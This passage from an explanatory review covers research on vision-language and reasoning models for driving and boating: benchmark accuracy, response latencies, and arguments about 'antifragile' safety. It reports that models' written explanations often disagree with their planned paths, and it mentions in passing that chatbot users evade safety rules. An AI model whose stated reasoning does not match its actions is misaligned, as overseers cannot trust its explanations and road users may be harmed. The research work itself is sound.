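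Choosing a manoeuvre was harder than describing the scene. The best model picked a manoeuvre that human raters accepted in 68% of the scenes, compared with 45% for always staying put and 50% for always keeping to the right. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52–80% for the model and 35–65% for keeping right), so the lead is promising but uncertain. The models rarely overlooked a fire, but they often missed the small flag that means divers are below. Of their descriptions of scenes with a diver's flag, 64% ranked in the worst quarter of all descriptions.

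In simulations of the fire scenes, the boat was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire after 10 seconds and 3.5 metres further away after a minute. Five runs with a real boat on the water showed that the sequence from alert to human takeover works, but the model took about 30 seconds to answer and the researchers raised the alerts by hand.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 rare driving scenes collected over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. The researchers measured how far each model's planned path was from a reference path and whether it matched the actions in the model's own explanation. NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 planned best, with an average error of 2.5 metres, while two older systems that don't reason in words were off by 10 metres or more.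 But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, was off by 22 metres, so reasoning did not guarantee good driving.

The models' planned paths frequently did not match their written explanations. In one scene, the explanation called for slowing down and steering slightly left because part of the lane was closed, but the planned path went straight at the same speed. The path matched every action in the explanation in only 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2 and 50% for the most consistent model. This measure is strict, and 56% of Alpamayo 2's actions matched when counted individually.

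When the explanation and the planned path disagreed, the explanation was usually right. Planning typically improved when the researchers extracted the actions from the text and computed a path from them. When they garbled the explanations into nonsense, the paths changed only a little. A sensible explanation therefore gives an engineer little assurance that the car will act on it. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes another way to examine this, which is to compare a model's decisions in the same scene with and without human reasons such as safety and fairness.

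Individual examples show driving models failing in several ways. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), researchers edited a cyclist into a picture of an intersection. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that the car should yield but planned a path that did not. When they added a pedestrian to another scene, its explanation was about steering around a truck. In an example from *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), a general model reported nothing unusual and kept its speed, while a version trained to look for early signs of danger identified an SUV braking hard ahead. In a simulation for *SteerVLA* (2026), a rival model correctly decided to slow down behind a vehicle but reacted too late and crashed.

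Pal ran Alpamayo 1.5 on a single consumer graphics card, where each answer took between 8.4 and 24 seconds. The model plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, so each path was out of date before it arrived. Pal therefore never lets the model drive directly. A conventional planner runs 20 times a second, proposes up to six options and blocks any that come too close to an obstacle, and the model picks from the rest. In 36 simulated runs totalling about 33 minutes, the car spent 23% of the time waiting for the model to suggest a way out of a deadlock. The simulator also gave the car the exact position of every object, which a car on a real street would not have.

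The measured response times mean very different things for a car and a sidewalk robot:

| Who or what responds | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2025 model in a test car | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 0.2 m |
| GPT-4.1, harbour scenes | 5.7 s | 79 m | 9 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, consumer graphics card (median) | 11 s | 153 m | 18 m |
| GPT-4, drone tests of 2024 | 19 s | 262 m | 31 m |
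| Person taking over an inland vessel | over 20 s | over 278 m | over 33 m |
| GPT-5, highest setting, harbour scenes | 59 s | 822 m | 99 m |

Faster hardware and better models will probably shorten these delays. A harder problem for the experiments is that rare scenes are not necessarily unforeseen. Another collection, *nuReasoning* (2026), includes types of scene that somebody had already thought of, such as animals, road debris, work zones and emergency vehicles. It also includes a scene only if the unusual element clearly changed how the recording car behaved, so it would exclude dangers that the car failed to react to, which might be the most instructive kind.

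### Whether systems should gain from shocks

Jin and Lee think a system should be "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve under stress, and not only able to withstand surprises. They argue that the world keeps changing and developers' models of it are always incomplete, so a system that passes one fixed test will gradually become less safe while its certificate stays the same. They want developers to keep exposing the system to new stresses after deployment and to correct their model of the world each time.

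They measure progress with the robustness gap Δ, the value a plan loses because the model behind it is wrong. After T rounds of updates, the average gap is

R(T) = (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)) / T.

A system is antifragile if its average gap, R(T), falls as T grows, and fragile if it rises. For example, gaps of 8, 4 and 2 in three successive years give averages of 8, 6 and 4.7, so that system is antifragile. A second system with a gap of 1 every year is not antifragile, although its gap is smaller in all three years. Jin and Lee reply that systems seldom keep a constant gap for long, because threats accumulate. Even so, the definition favors systems that start badly and improve, and on a road people can get hurt before the system improves.

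Improving a system after an accident does not help the victim. Elhafsi and colleagues made this point about driving two years earlier, calling it "unacceptable to let failures occur and hope to fix them in the future". Jin and Lee take one of their main examples from chatbots, where users often find a way around the safety rules within days of an update. Most of these failures do so little harm that developers can learn from them afterwards, but a car that drags a pedestrian does too much harm for that approach.

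Jin and Lee want to keep the usual safeguards and create the shocks deliberately, in simulations or small trials where the system can recover from failure, rather than learn from casualties. This answers the objection for any shock that somebody can think of staging. Waymo could have simulated a city-wide power cut with hundreds of cars and a few dozen supervisors, and Cruise could have put a dummy under a car. But nobody can stage an unknown unknown, so the system will first encounter it on the street, and learning can then reduce only the number of later victims. Jin and Lee suggest a shared register of failures, modelled on the public list of software vulnerabilities, so that other companies could at least learn from one company's accident.

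Learning can also introduce new dangers. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, call an adaptation safe only if neither the new configuration nor the switch to it contributes to a hazard. They imagine a city that suddenly paints some kerbs red, so that a delivery robot can no longer find the edge of the pavement. A robot that adjusts its own settings might cope sooner than one that waits for an update, but if it learns the wrong edge, it could drive into traffic. Its developers would have to check each possible change before allowing it, which is difficult when they did not foresee the reason for it.

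Some tests can be run only in live operation, and for these Jin and Lee call for users' consent and a fallback. Passengers can consent when they book a ride, but the pedestrians and cyclists around the car have no chance to.
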